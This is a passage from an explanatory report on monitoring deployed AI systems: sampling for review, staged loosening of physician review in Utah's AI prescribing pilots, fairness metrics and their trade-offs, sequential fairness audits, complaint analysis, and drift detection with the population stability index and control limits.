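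A random sample gives little information about small groups. Of the 600 applications, about 112 would come from Group B, and probably only one or two of those would be irregular. The agency can sample more heavily from a small group, or from wherever it expects more errors.

Suppose that 3,015 of the unflagged applications scored just below the cut-off and include 150 of the missed cases, while the other 15,000 include 100. If the agency reviews 400 applications from the first group and 200 from the second, it should find about 21 irregular ones instead of eight. To estimate the total, it must multiply each group's error rate by the group's size and add the results. Dividing 21 by 600 would give 3.5%, more than double the true rate.

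The weighted sample finds more errors, but in this example it estimates their number slightly less precisely, to within about 180 cases instead of 170, because only 200 investigations represent the larger set of 15,000 applications. An agency that wanted a more precise estimate would shift some investigations back to that set. If it stopped sampling the set, it could never discover that it had misjudged where the risk lay.

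Doctronic's pilot could weight its reviews towards riskier medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for physicians to review 5–10% of all renewals each month in the pilot's final phase. The medicines on its list range from vitamin C to apixaban, a blood thinner, and a mistake with apixaban could do far more harm. Physicians could review a larger share of the blood-thinner renewals without working longer hours if they reviewed hardly any of the vitamin renewals.

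### Loosening review in stages

Reviewing everything is most useful and most feasible when a system is new, because its operator knows least about how it behaves and usually has few cases to review. Utah's two pilots start by reviewing every case and then reduce review in stages.

| Pilot | Physicians review before the prescription goes out | Physicians review afterwards | Physicians review a sample |
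|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals) | First 250 patients, since changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | First 100 patients, with two physicians reviewing each prescription | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

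Reviewing after the fact spares patients a wait and still shows how often the AI errs, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm. Under weekly review, a Nolla patient might use an unsuitable cream for several days before a physician noticed. That may be acceptable with mild acne but would be harder to accept with a blood thinner, although Doctronic's patients are already taking the medicine.

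In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state declined, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. This answered the board's concern only for the first phase. The original agreement listed measures for the company to track, such as how often physicians agreed with the AI, but did not specify the results required to move to the next phase.

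Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval before its pilot moves to each new stage, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, which allows time for some side effects to appear. The state also requires that the AI has missed no hard stops. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol, so Nolla cannot loosen these requirements on its own.

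### What should permit a step, and what should reverse it

A system's agreement rate can depend on how its operator counts agreement. Fierce Healthcare reported that in Doctronic's first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one physician approved. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's pass mark of 95%.

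Asking a second physician is reasonable because doctors often disagree, and here the second usually disagreed with the first one's request. But getting a second opinion only when the first physician disagreed with the AI can only raise the AI's score. A fairer test would also send the second physician a random sample of the cases where the first agreed with the AI. The physicians in this count worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

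An agreement rate based on few cases is also imprecise. If physicians agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as low as about 89%. A minor disagreement over dosage also lowers the rate as much as a disagreement over a dangerous prescription. Doctronic therefore graded its disagreements by medical risk. About three months into the pilot, it had rated none of its reported disagreements as more serious than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A sensible condition for loosening review would combine an agreement rate with a limit on serious disagreements.

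The absence of serious harm in a small pilot proves little. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3%. If another 500 patients also had none, the limit would fall to 0.5%, or one patient in 200. That would still be far too high for a medicine that could kill. It may be acceptable for acne creams because they seldom do serious harm, so the short list of medicines protects Nolla's patients more than the staged review does.

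In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, also pointed to more than 10,000 cases the company had tested beforehand. Such tests can support claims about the AI's recommendations, but they are weaker evidence of how new patients will use the medicines or react to them.

Good results with some cases do not automatically justify loosening review for others. Utah recognised this when it changed Doctronic's agreement to require 250 prescriptions in each medication group before the company can seek approval to move that group to the second phase. Before the change, if only 25 of the first 250 prescriptions had been for blood thinners, an error-free record would still have been consistent with an error rate of up to about 12% for that group. With no errors in 250 blood thinner prescriptions, the upper limit would be about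 1.2%.

In the last stage, a fixed percentage can be misleading because the chance of detecting a problem changes with the number of outputs. If Nolla issued 300 prescriptions a month and one in 200 were wrong, a 10% sample would contain 30 prescriptions and have only a 14% chance of including a wrong one. At 30,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 3,000 and almost certainly reveal the problem. An organisation should therefore decide what error rate it needs to detect, work out how many cases that takes, and only then convert the number into a percentage.

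Utah has also decided in advance when to return to full physician review. A company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. After a report, the AI stops prescribing independently and physicians go back to reviewing everything. These triggers are sound, but they depend on someone noticing the harm and reporting it. A slow decline in quality might not set off any of them, so a fall in the agreement rate among sampled cases should also bring back fuller review.

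A substantial change to the system or its use should also prompt a new decision about how closely people review its outputs. If Doctronic tuned its AI to approve more renewals, the earlier agreement rate would apply only to the previous version. Fadul hopes that Nolla can eventually treat patients as young as 13, but results from adults would not be enough to decide how closely physicians should review prescriptions for teenagers.

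An organisation that has loosened its review may no longer employ enough people to go back to full review. Nolla can stop the AI from prescribing until its physicians catch up. The benefits agency cannot stop paying families, and its ten caseworkers could not investigate all 20,000 applications. It therefore needs to decide beforehand which applications it would check first and which it would pay unchecked.

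## Finding bias in the outputs of a live system

Each time a caseworker at the benefits agency closes an investigation, the agency learns whether the model was right about one applicant. An analyst can sort those findings by group to look for bias, but the result depends on which metric they compare. People have examined the same system with different metrics and reached opposite conclusions about its fairness.

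### Measures of fairness

The selection-rate ratio divides the share of one group that gets a favourable result by the share of another group that gets it. Under the four-fifths rule, a screening test from US employment discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. The ratio is popular partly because it requires no ground truth.

For the benefits agency, the favourable result is an application that goes through without a flag. That happens to 84.4% of applications from Group B and 91.5% of those from Group A. The ratio is 0.92, so the model passes.

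| Measure | Formula, applied to each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged share | Unflagged / all applications | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| False positive rate | Legitimate and flagged / all legitimate | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| True positive rate (recall) | Irregular and flagged / all irregular | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Precision | Irregular and flagged / all flagged | 44.1% | 24.0% |
| Base rate | Irregular / all applications | 5.0% | 5.0% |

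The second row shows that a legitimate applicant in Group B is 2.5 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in Group A, a disparity the four-fifths rule missed. The rule is weak here because the model flags few people in either group, which keeps both unflagged shares high. A model that flagged 1% of Group A and 10% of Group B would also pass, with a ratio of 0.91.

The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes how Lucas and colleagues compared four models that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of colorectal cancer surgery. In the records of 112,077 patients, the models passed the four-fifths rule, a test for bias, for Black patients compared with White patients, but all four had error rates that differed between racial groups.

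A stricter standard, often called error rate balance, requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. The benefits model has equal true positive rates, catching three quarters of irregular applications in each group, but its false positive rate is much higher for Group B.

A score is calibrated across groups if, for every value *s*, P(irregular | score = *s*, Group A) = P(irregular | score = *s*, Group B). Caseworkers at the benefits agency see only whether the model flagged an application, so for them the score has two values. An unflagged application has about a 1.4% chance of being irregular in Group A and 1.5% in Group B, which is close enough to count as calibrated. A flagged application has a 44% chance in Group A and 24% in Group B, so the same flag is much weaker evidence against a Group B applicant.

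### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analysed the records of 6,150 defendants and showed that both sides' figures were correct.

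The explanation is an identity that links the measures within any group. If *p* is the group's base rate, then:

False positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

This follows from the definitions. The number of correct flags is the number of irregular cases times the true positive rate, and the precision determines how many wrong flags come with them. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of legitimate cases gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

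Suppose 10% of Group B's applications were irregular instead of 5%. If the benefits model had the same precision and recall for both groups, it would wrongly flag 10.6% of legitimate applicants in Group B and 5% in Group A. The agency could lower Group B's false positive rate to 5% without changing recall, but then 62.5% of flags in Group B would be correct, compared with 44.1% in Group A. Members of Group A could fairly object that the agency was investigating them on weaker evidence.

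Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores meant as probabilities. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among people who have the predicted property is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people who lack it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate.

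Let *p* be a group's base rate of irregular cases, *x* the average score of those cases, and *y* the average score of the legitimate ones. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. Rearranging gives *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*), unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). With that exception, two groups with the same *x* and *y* must have the same base rate.

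Organisations can misuse these results to excuse any disparity. In the benefits agency both groups have a base rate of 5%, so equal treatment on every measure is mathematically possible, and the gap between 5% and 12.5% is a fault of the model. Where base rates do differ, the identity shows how much of a gap the difference accounts for. With base rates of 5% and 6%, equal precision and recall would produce false positive rates of 5% and about 6.1%.

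The base rates may also be wrong. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, tools like COMPAS predict future arrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on what people do. If caseworkers have investigated Group B more often or more thoroughly, they will have found more irregularities there. An agency should estimate base rates from random samples before it attributes a disparity to them.

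When base rates really differ, somebody has to choose which measure to equalise. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. A sensible approach is to start with who is harmed when the system is wrong. If a flag delays a family's payment, the false positive rate among legitimate applicants matters most. If a high score brings extra health care, the greater harm is to sick people who are scored too low, so the true positive rate matters more.

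Amsterdam reasoned this way about Smart Check, its welfare model. According to figures published by Lighthouse Reports, the first version had a false positive rate of 43.9% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% for Dutch ones. But when the model flagged a Dutch applicant it was wrong 39.6% of the time, against 33.3% for a non-Dutch applicant. The model was therefore biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations do harm. It argued that the error rate among flagged applicants was mainly about efficiency.

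### When the agency does not know who is in which group

All of these calculations require the analyst to know each applicant's group. Rao and colleagues identify a lack of insight into users' characteristics as one of the gaps in monitoring deployed systems. An agency may never have collected this information, or may have deliberately withheld it from the people who build the model.

The agency can invite applicants to state their group on a voluntary form that caseworkers cannot see, although those who answer may differ from those who don't. It can also ask another body that holds the information to do the calculation and return only totals. Amsterdam did this for Lighthouse Reports, which had to trust the city's figures but found no sign that the city had altered them.

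If neither is possible, the analyst can guess group membership from something like a postcode. Wrong guesses usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the analyst is right about 70% of the applicants assigned to Group B and 90% of those assigned to Group A. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged, the measured false positive rate would be 10.3% for Group B instead of 12.5%, and 5.8% for Group A instead of 5%. The gap shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 4.5, so a small measured gap based on guesses is poor evidence of fairness.

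### When only investigated cases have a known answer

The agency knows whether an application is irregular only if it was flagged or was among the few unflagged ones sampled. This makes some measures much less certain than others. Suppose the sample shows only that between 0.5% and 5% of Group B's 3,375 unflagged applications are irregular. The false positive rate would then lie between 12.4% and 12.9%, because nearly all the unflagged applications are legitimate either way, but the true positive rate could lie anywhere between 47% and 90%.

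An agency with few irregular cases can therefore compare false positive rates with some confidence long before it can say whether the model misses more irregular cases in one group than the other. The shortcut works only where irregular cases are uncommon and investigators judge both groups alike. If investigators more readily call a Group B application irregular, they will record some wrong flags as correct, and the disparity will look smaller than it is. The agency can check for this by giving a second investigator a sample of closed files with names and other signs of group removed.

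To get better evidence before its live pilot, Amsterdam had experts re-examine the recent applications that Smart Check flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

### How many cases a comparison needs

An analyst who finds a gap has to know whether it could be due to chance. Statisticians usually plan a test so that it raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no gap, and detects a real gap of a stated size 80% of the time (80% power). For false positive rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of legitimate cases needed in each group is approximately:

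*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power. The analyst needs about 220 legitimate cases per group to detect a difference between 5% and 12.5%, but more than 8,000 to detect one between 5% and 6%, because the required number is divided by the square of the gap. Group B supplies 3,800 legitimate applications a month, so the agency could find the large gap within days but would need over two months of data to find the small one.

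Smaller batches give imprecise estimates of bias. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a monitoring service that measured the gap in selection rates in ten successive batches of 1,000 people from census data. The confidence intervals were 6.7 to 10.9 percentage points wide, so a gap of three points in one batch would be impossible to distinguish from no gap.

Comparing true positive rates takes more work, because only irregular cases count. To tell a rate of 75% from one of 60%, the analyst would need about 150 irregular cases per group. If one application in 20 is irregular, finding that many would take about 3,000 randomly chosen investigations per group, and all ten caseworkers would need a month and a half for each group.

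Small groups are even harder to check, and the worst-treated people may belong to a small group within a group. GAO cites tests in which facial recognition generally performed better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. Checking one characteristic at a time can miss such a problem completely. For example, a model might wrongly flag 5% of men and 10% of women in Group A, and 10% of men and 5% of women in Group B. If the four subgroups are the same size, the rate of wrong flags is 7.5% for men, women, Group A and Group B alike.

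Testing every combination, however, makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, a fair model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The analyst can divide the 5% by 20 and test each comparison at 0.25%, but this raises the number of cases needed to detect the gap between 5% and 12.5% from about 220 to about 420 per group. It is better to choose in advance a few combinations where harm is most likely, and to pool several months of data or investigate extra cases from the smallest groups.

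Some monitoring software hides groups below a minimum size. In one test of the service described in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, a minimum of 500 removed a group of 488 people from the results. Hiding small groups avoids alarms caused by noise, but a manager might take a group's absence to mean that no bias was found. The agency should show the group with its wide confidence interval, unless doing so could identify individuals.

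### Checking again and again

A live system needs repeated checks, and each check can raise a false alarm. If an analyst tests a fair model every month on new data at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Adding new cases to the old ones and retesting each time also makes a false alarm more likely, because the analyst stops as soon as chance variation produces a significant result. Overseers who investigate several false alarms may start ignoring real ones.

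The analyst could make each test stricter than the one before. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this method for comparison, in which the allowed chance of a false alarm halves with every batch so that the total stays within 5%. By the sixth batch the allowed chance is below 0.1%, and the test would detect only a very large gap.

Chugg and colleagues propose a sequential test, which an analyst can check after every case and stop at any time. The analyst acts like a gambler who suspects the system is unfair and bets pretend money that it is. A simple version for the benefits agency would work as follows.

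The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and draws one legitimate application from each group. If the model flagged only the Group B application, the analyst's money grows by half. If it flagged only the Group A application, the analyst loses half. If it flagged both or neither, the amount stays the same. The analyst then draws another pair and bets the resulting amount.

If the model is fair, wins and losses are equally likely and the analyst cannot make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is then at most 5%, however long the game lasts. An analyst who raises an alarm only at that point therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life. With the agency's actual rates, wins would be almost three times as common as losses, and the money would reach that level after fewer than 200 pairs on average.

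In the full method, the size and direction of each bet depend on earlier results, so the analyst need not guess which group is worse off. Chugg and colleagues tried it on credit, census and health insurance data. When they repeated ordinary tests without correction, the tests raised far too many false alarms. The betting test kept false alarms within its set limit and almost always detected unfairness soonest for a given rate of false alarms. If the analyst knows each case's chance of selection, the test can also use a sample that the agency drew unevenly, such as one weighted towards risky applications, though it then takes longer to reach a result.

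Few organisations would act on a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, so the test can include a tolerance. The number of cases needed then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of two points, the agency's gap of 7.5 points would still show up quickly, but a gap of 2.5 points could take more than a hundred times as long. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports this problem in experiments with a different sequential test, which can also show that a system complies. When a model's gap was close to the tolerance, the audit often ran out of cases before reaching a conclusion. An agency should decide beforehand whether to respond to an inconclusive result by keeping the system running, narrowing its use or paying for more investigations.

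A test can flag bias but doesn't measure its size. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update an estimate of the disparity after every decision. In the stricter version, the margin of error holds simultaneously across the whole run, so an overseer can check the estimate daily without making the margin less reliable.

### Smart Check: bias that changed direction

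Amsterdam's experience shows why an organisation has to repeat these comparisons after correcting a model. The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

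The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among applications that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and deserving investigation, and after retraining, the gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other disparities. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew after the reweighting.

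From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The caseworkers' selections had earlier shown bias against the same two groups.

The city's account is more cautious. According to its project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both accounts of the bias could be true. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, a relative difference of 22%, the city would have needed about 1,400 people of each sex to detect the difference reliably. With fewer people, chance variation over three months can look like a real reversal.

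The claim of fewer false positives is harder to assess because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could no longer compare the two. If the city had sent a random sample of applications through the old process, it would have known how both treated similar applicants in the same months.

### Fairness drift in surgical risk models

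The pilot lasted only three months, but Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models for a decade, using 1,739,666 operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on cases from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured performance by race and by sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its predictions for the whole population deteriorated, which happened between two and six times.

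The pneumonia model was at first slightly more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Over the following years its accuracy fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, so a gap opened and widened. Recalibration improved the model for both groups but did not close the gap. The gap in false positive rates between men and women grew in all three original models. Recalibration returned this gap almost to its original size in the model for hospital returns, reduced its growth in the model for deaths and made no difference in the pneumonia model.

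The pneumonia model's accuracy gap between men and women widened, but its calibration gap narrowed because its predictions for men had become worse. Recalibration then helped men more than women and restored the calibration gap. Men accounted for about nine in ten operations, so an update that suited the average patient mostly suited men. An overseer who watched only the calibration gap would have recorded progress when the predictions for men got worse and a setback when recalibration improved them. Dashboards should therefore show each group's figure beside the difference.

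The researchers built these models for the study, based on a widely used surgical risk calculator, so the results show that fairness can drift but not how often it does in deployed systems. They also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. Even this large dataset was too small for some groups, and the researchers could compare only Black and White patients. It included 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients after 2013, or about 290 a quarter, which would mean about three deaths a quarter at the overall death rate of 1%.

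### Paired prompts for systems that write text

A system that generates text may produce no flags to count and have no single correct answer. If the benefits agency uses a language model to summarise applicants' files for investigators, an analyst can test the model with paired prompts. These are two versions of the same input that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as a first name, a pronoun or a country of birth. If the summaries differ systematically, the marker caused the difference, because nothing else in the input changed.

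The analyst first chooses an outcome to count, such as whether the summary advises a closer look at the applicant. Suppose that in 500 pairs, 100 of the Group A versions and 120 of the Group B versions get this advice. Treated as two separate samples, 20% and 24% are too close to rule out chance. But both versions got the advice in 80 of the pairs, only the Group A version got it in 20, and only the Group B version got it in 40. Only the 60 pairs whose two versions had different outcomes are evidence about bias. If the marker made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1% of the time.

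Many models vary their answers to identical inputs, so the analyst should also run some unchanged files twice to see how often the advice differs by chance. People should read a sample of the pairs too, because a summary can describe one applicant as "confused" and the other as "evasive" while making the same recommendation.

Paired prompts avoid two of the obstacles above, since the analyst assigns the group and needs no ground truth. But they detect only the direct effect of the marker. The US health-care model that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. A name can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, so the analyst should use many names for each group.

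### Complaints and what affected people know

Every method described so far requires the analyst to decide in advance which groups to compare. People who deal with the system may notice problems affecting a group the agency has never recorded. An adviser who helps claimants with their forms might see that the model keeps flagging seasonal workers, whose income varies from month to month. GAO tells auditors to ask how far people affected by the outputs can test the system themselves and give feedback.

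Complaints are a more regular source of evidence, but an applicant who is wrongly flagged rarely knows whether the mistake was isolated. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a 2025 paper, argues that organisations therefore have to pool reports and break them down by group, instead of only resolving them one at a time. In its example, analysts using the US system for reporting vaccine side effects could have confirmed sooner who was most at risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, if they had divided reports of the condition by demographic group.

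*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a sequential test. The analyst compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users, and can test many overlapping groups at once. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed the disparity.

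Group B makes up 20% of the benefits agency's applicants. If it filed 35% of the complaints, it would be over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Some groups may complain more readily than others, so Dai and colleagues divide this factor by an allowance for the difference. If the agency assumes that, for the same amount of harm, Group B files at most 25% more complaints than applicants in general, it can conclude that Group B's members suffer harm at least 1.4 times (1.75 / 1.25) as often as the average applicant.

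The agency cannot check that assumption from the complaints alone. Group B receives 38% of the model's wrong flags, and would make 38% of the complaints if everyone were equally likely to complain. If its members were half as likely to complain as Group A's, perhaps because the form was available in only one language, they would make 24%, and the disparity would almost disappear from the complaints. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops also warned that most people ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. A surplus of complaints from one group is a good reason to investigate a random sample of its cases, but the agency should not be reassured by a low number until it has asked people in that group whether they knew they could complain.

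## Noticing when a system's behaviour changes over time

The benefits model could treat both groups alike in January and wrongly flag far more of Group B by June, even if nobody had altered it. Its errors could also grow for everyone, because later cases may differ from those it learned from. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields and found that performance fell over time in 91% of them. The review warns that this figure should not be taken as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate, but it is reason enough to plan for deterioration.

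In GAO's traffic example, the pandemic could have caused both data drift and model drift. The empty roads of 2020 produced inputs that were rare in the 2019 data used to train the model, which is data drift. If the same number of cars at 8 a.m. also began to produce a shorter queue, perhaps because commuters no longer headed for the same few offices, that would be model drift. Phishing detection, another of GAO's examples, is prone to model drift because an email that looks like an ordinary invoice may be safe one year and an attack the next.

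The benefits agency would see data drift if a large employer closed and many more applicants had irregular incomes. The new forged payslips would cause model drift, because documents that used to indicate a legitimate application would no longer do so.

An analyst can detect data drift, a change in the inputs, from the inputs alone, but needs ground truth to confirm model drift, a fall in the model's performance. Either can happen without the other, so a change in the mix of applicants doesn't show that a model has got worse at assessing them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a fall in performance larger than the organisation has agreed to tolerate.

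Dolin and colleagues also describe label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common but the cases look the same, as when flu spreads in winter. This can make a metric misleading. If irregular applications rose from 5% to 10% of the total, and the benefits model kept its recall of 75% and its false positive rate of 6.5%, its precision would rise from 38% to 56%, even though it would be no better at telling irregular applications from the rest.

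### A monitoring plan

A monitoring plan sets out what an organisation logs, how often it checks, what it compares the results with, how much change it accepts and who reads the results. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's plans, which also name who must act and what they must do. The plans cover whether the software runs properly, whether the model stays accurate as medical practice changes, and whether clinicians and patients still benefit. An accurate model can still be useless, for example if nurses have stopped reading its warnings.

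Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health-care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

A plan for the benefits agency might look like this.

| What the agency logs | How often it checks | Baseline | Acceptable range | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with missing or late income records | Daily | First six months of use | Up to 2% | IT manager |
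| Share of applications flagged | Weekly | First six months of use | 8.6% to 11.2% | Data analyst |
| Spread of scores and main inputs | Monthly | First six months of use | No band moves by more than 5 percentage points | Data analyst |
| False positive rate, overall and by group | Monthly, once investigations close | Agreed limit | Up to 5% | Head of claims |
| Recall, estimated from random samples | Every six months | Agreed limit | At least 70% | Head of investigations |

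The choice of baseline affects what the agency can notice. Training data can be a poor baseline because it may never have resembled real applications, as happened in Amsterdam. Comparing each month with the one before hides slow change. If the share of flagged applications rose by 0.3 percentage points a month, no single monthly rise would stand out from chance variation, but after a year the share would have gone from 9.9% to 13.5%. The agency can avoid both problems by comparing against a fixed period of live use that it has checked thoroughly.

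GAO advises checking more often where wrong outputs do more harm, and the agency can estimate how much harm more frequent checks would prevent. Suppose a fault doubled the benefits model's false positive rate to 13%, so that the agency wrongly held 1,235 more payments a month. If the fault began at a random moment and the next check caught it, it would affect an average of about 620 extra families under monthly checks and about 140 under weekly ones. GAO also tells auditors to ask whether the frequency is feasible, since daily checks don't help if nobody has time to read the results.

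Some events should prompt a check even when no review is scheduled. Gaube and colleagues combine weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts in performance and software updates. In their radiology example, overseers also watch for clusters of overrides, IT support requests and changes in how long clinicians take to deal with the AI's output.

Interpreting the results takes more than one kind of knowledge. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. In the benefits agency, an analyst might see the number of flags rise, the head of claims might know that a factory had closed, and the IT manager might know that the application form had changed that week.

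### The population stability index

To compare the spread of scores with the baseline, many organisations use the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, call it the most widely used measure of its kind. An analyst divides the scores into bands and calculates:

PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

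The sum runs over all the bands. Both factors are positive when a band grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total. Suppose the benefits model's scores change as follows.

| Score band | Baseline share | Current share | Difference | ln(current / baseline) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
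| High | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. The agency's 0.063 therefore counts as stable, although the top band, which produces all the model's flags, has grown by half. If the model still flagged the same share of that band, flags would rise from 1,985 to about 2,980 a month, and caseworkers would have 26 minutes for each instead of 39.

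In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the cut-offs to an example that Lewis published in 1994 and call them arbitrary because they do not depend on the number of cases. In simulations with ten bands and 50 cases, the index passed 0.25 in 24% of runs even though the population had not changed. With a moderate shift (a true value of 0.1), the index passed 0.25 in 55% of runs with 50 cases and in 0.03% of runs with 500. The same shift could therefore lead a small lender, but not a larger one, to rebuild its model.

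Analysts can allow for sample size by multiplying the PSI by the number of cases. If nothing has changed, the product approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With three bands, it would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. The agency's product is 20,000 × 0.063, or about 1,260, which is far too large to be due to chance. With 50 applications, it would be about 3, which could easily be due to chance.

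In a large population, however, this test picks up trivial changes. With 20,000 applications, a PSI of 0.0003 would raise an alarm. Potgieter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance how far any band may move, and testing whether the change exceeds that limit. The agency's plan allows five percentage points, and the top band moved by ten. A manager can also understand and dispute a limit of five points more easily than a PSI of 0.1.

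A model can lose accuracy even when the PSI is low. *From prediction to practice* describes a hospital model that predicted which patients would miss MRI appointments. Its most predictive input was whether the reason for the appointment read "None Given". The share of appointments with that entry fell from 13–15% in 2015–2019 to 5–6% by the time the hospital began acting on the predictions. A fall from 14% to 5.5%, with all other reasons grouped together, would give a PSI of 0.087, which is conventionally considered stable. During an earlier 13-month live test, the model's AUROC had already dropped from 0.65 to 0.61. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who misses an appointment above a random one who attends, and guessing would give 0.5. The researchers attributed part of the drop to data drift.

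### Control limits and false alarms

An analyst can set control limits for a single figure, such as the share of applications flagged, to mark the range that chance variation normally produces. The baseline share is 9.9%. With 20,000 applications a month, the monthly share has a standard deviation of √(0.099 × 0.901 / 20,000), or 0.21 percentage points. Limits three standard deviations either side of the baseline run from 9.3% to 10.6%, and an unchanged system would fall outside them about once in 370 checks. Only about 4,600 applications arrive each week, so the weekly limits are wider, from 8.6% to 11.2%. Applications also vary with the seasons, so the analyst should widen the limits if past stable months varied more than the formula predicts.

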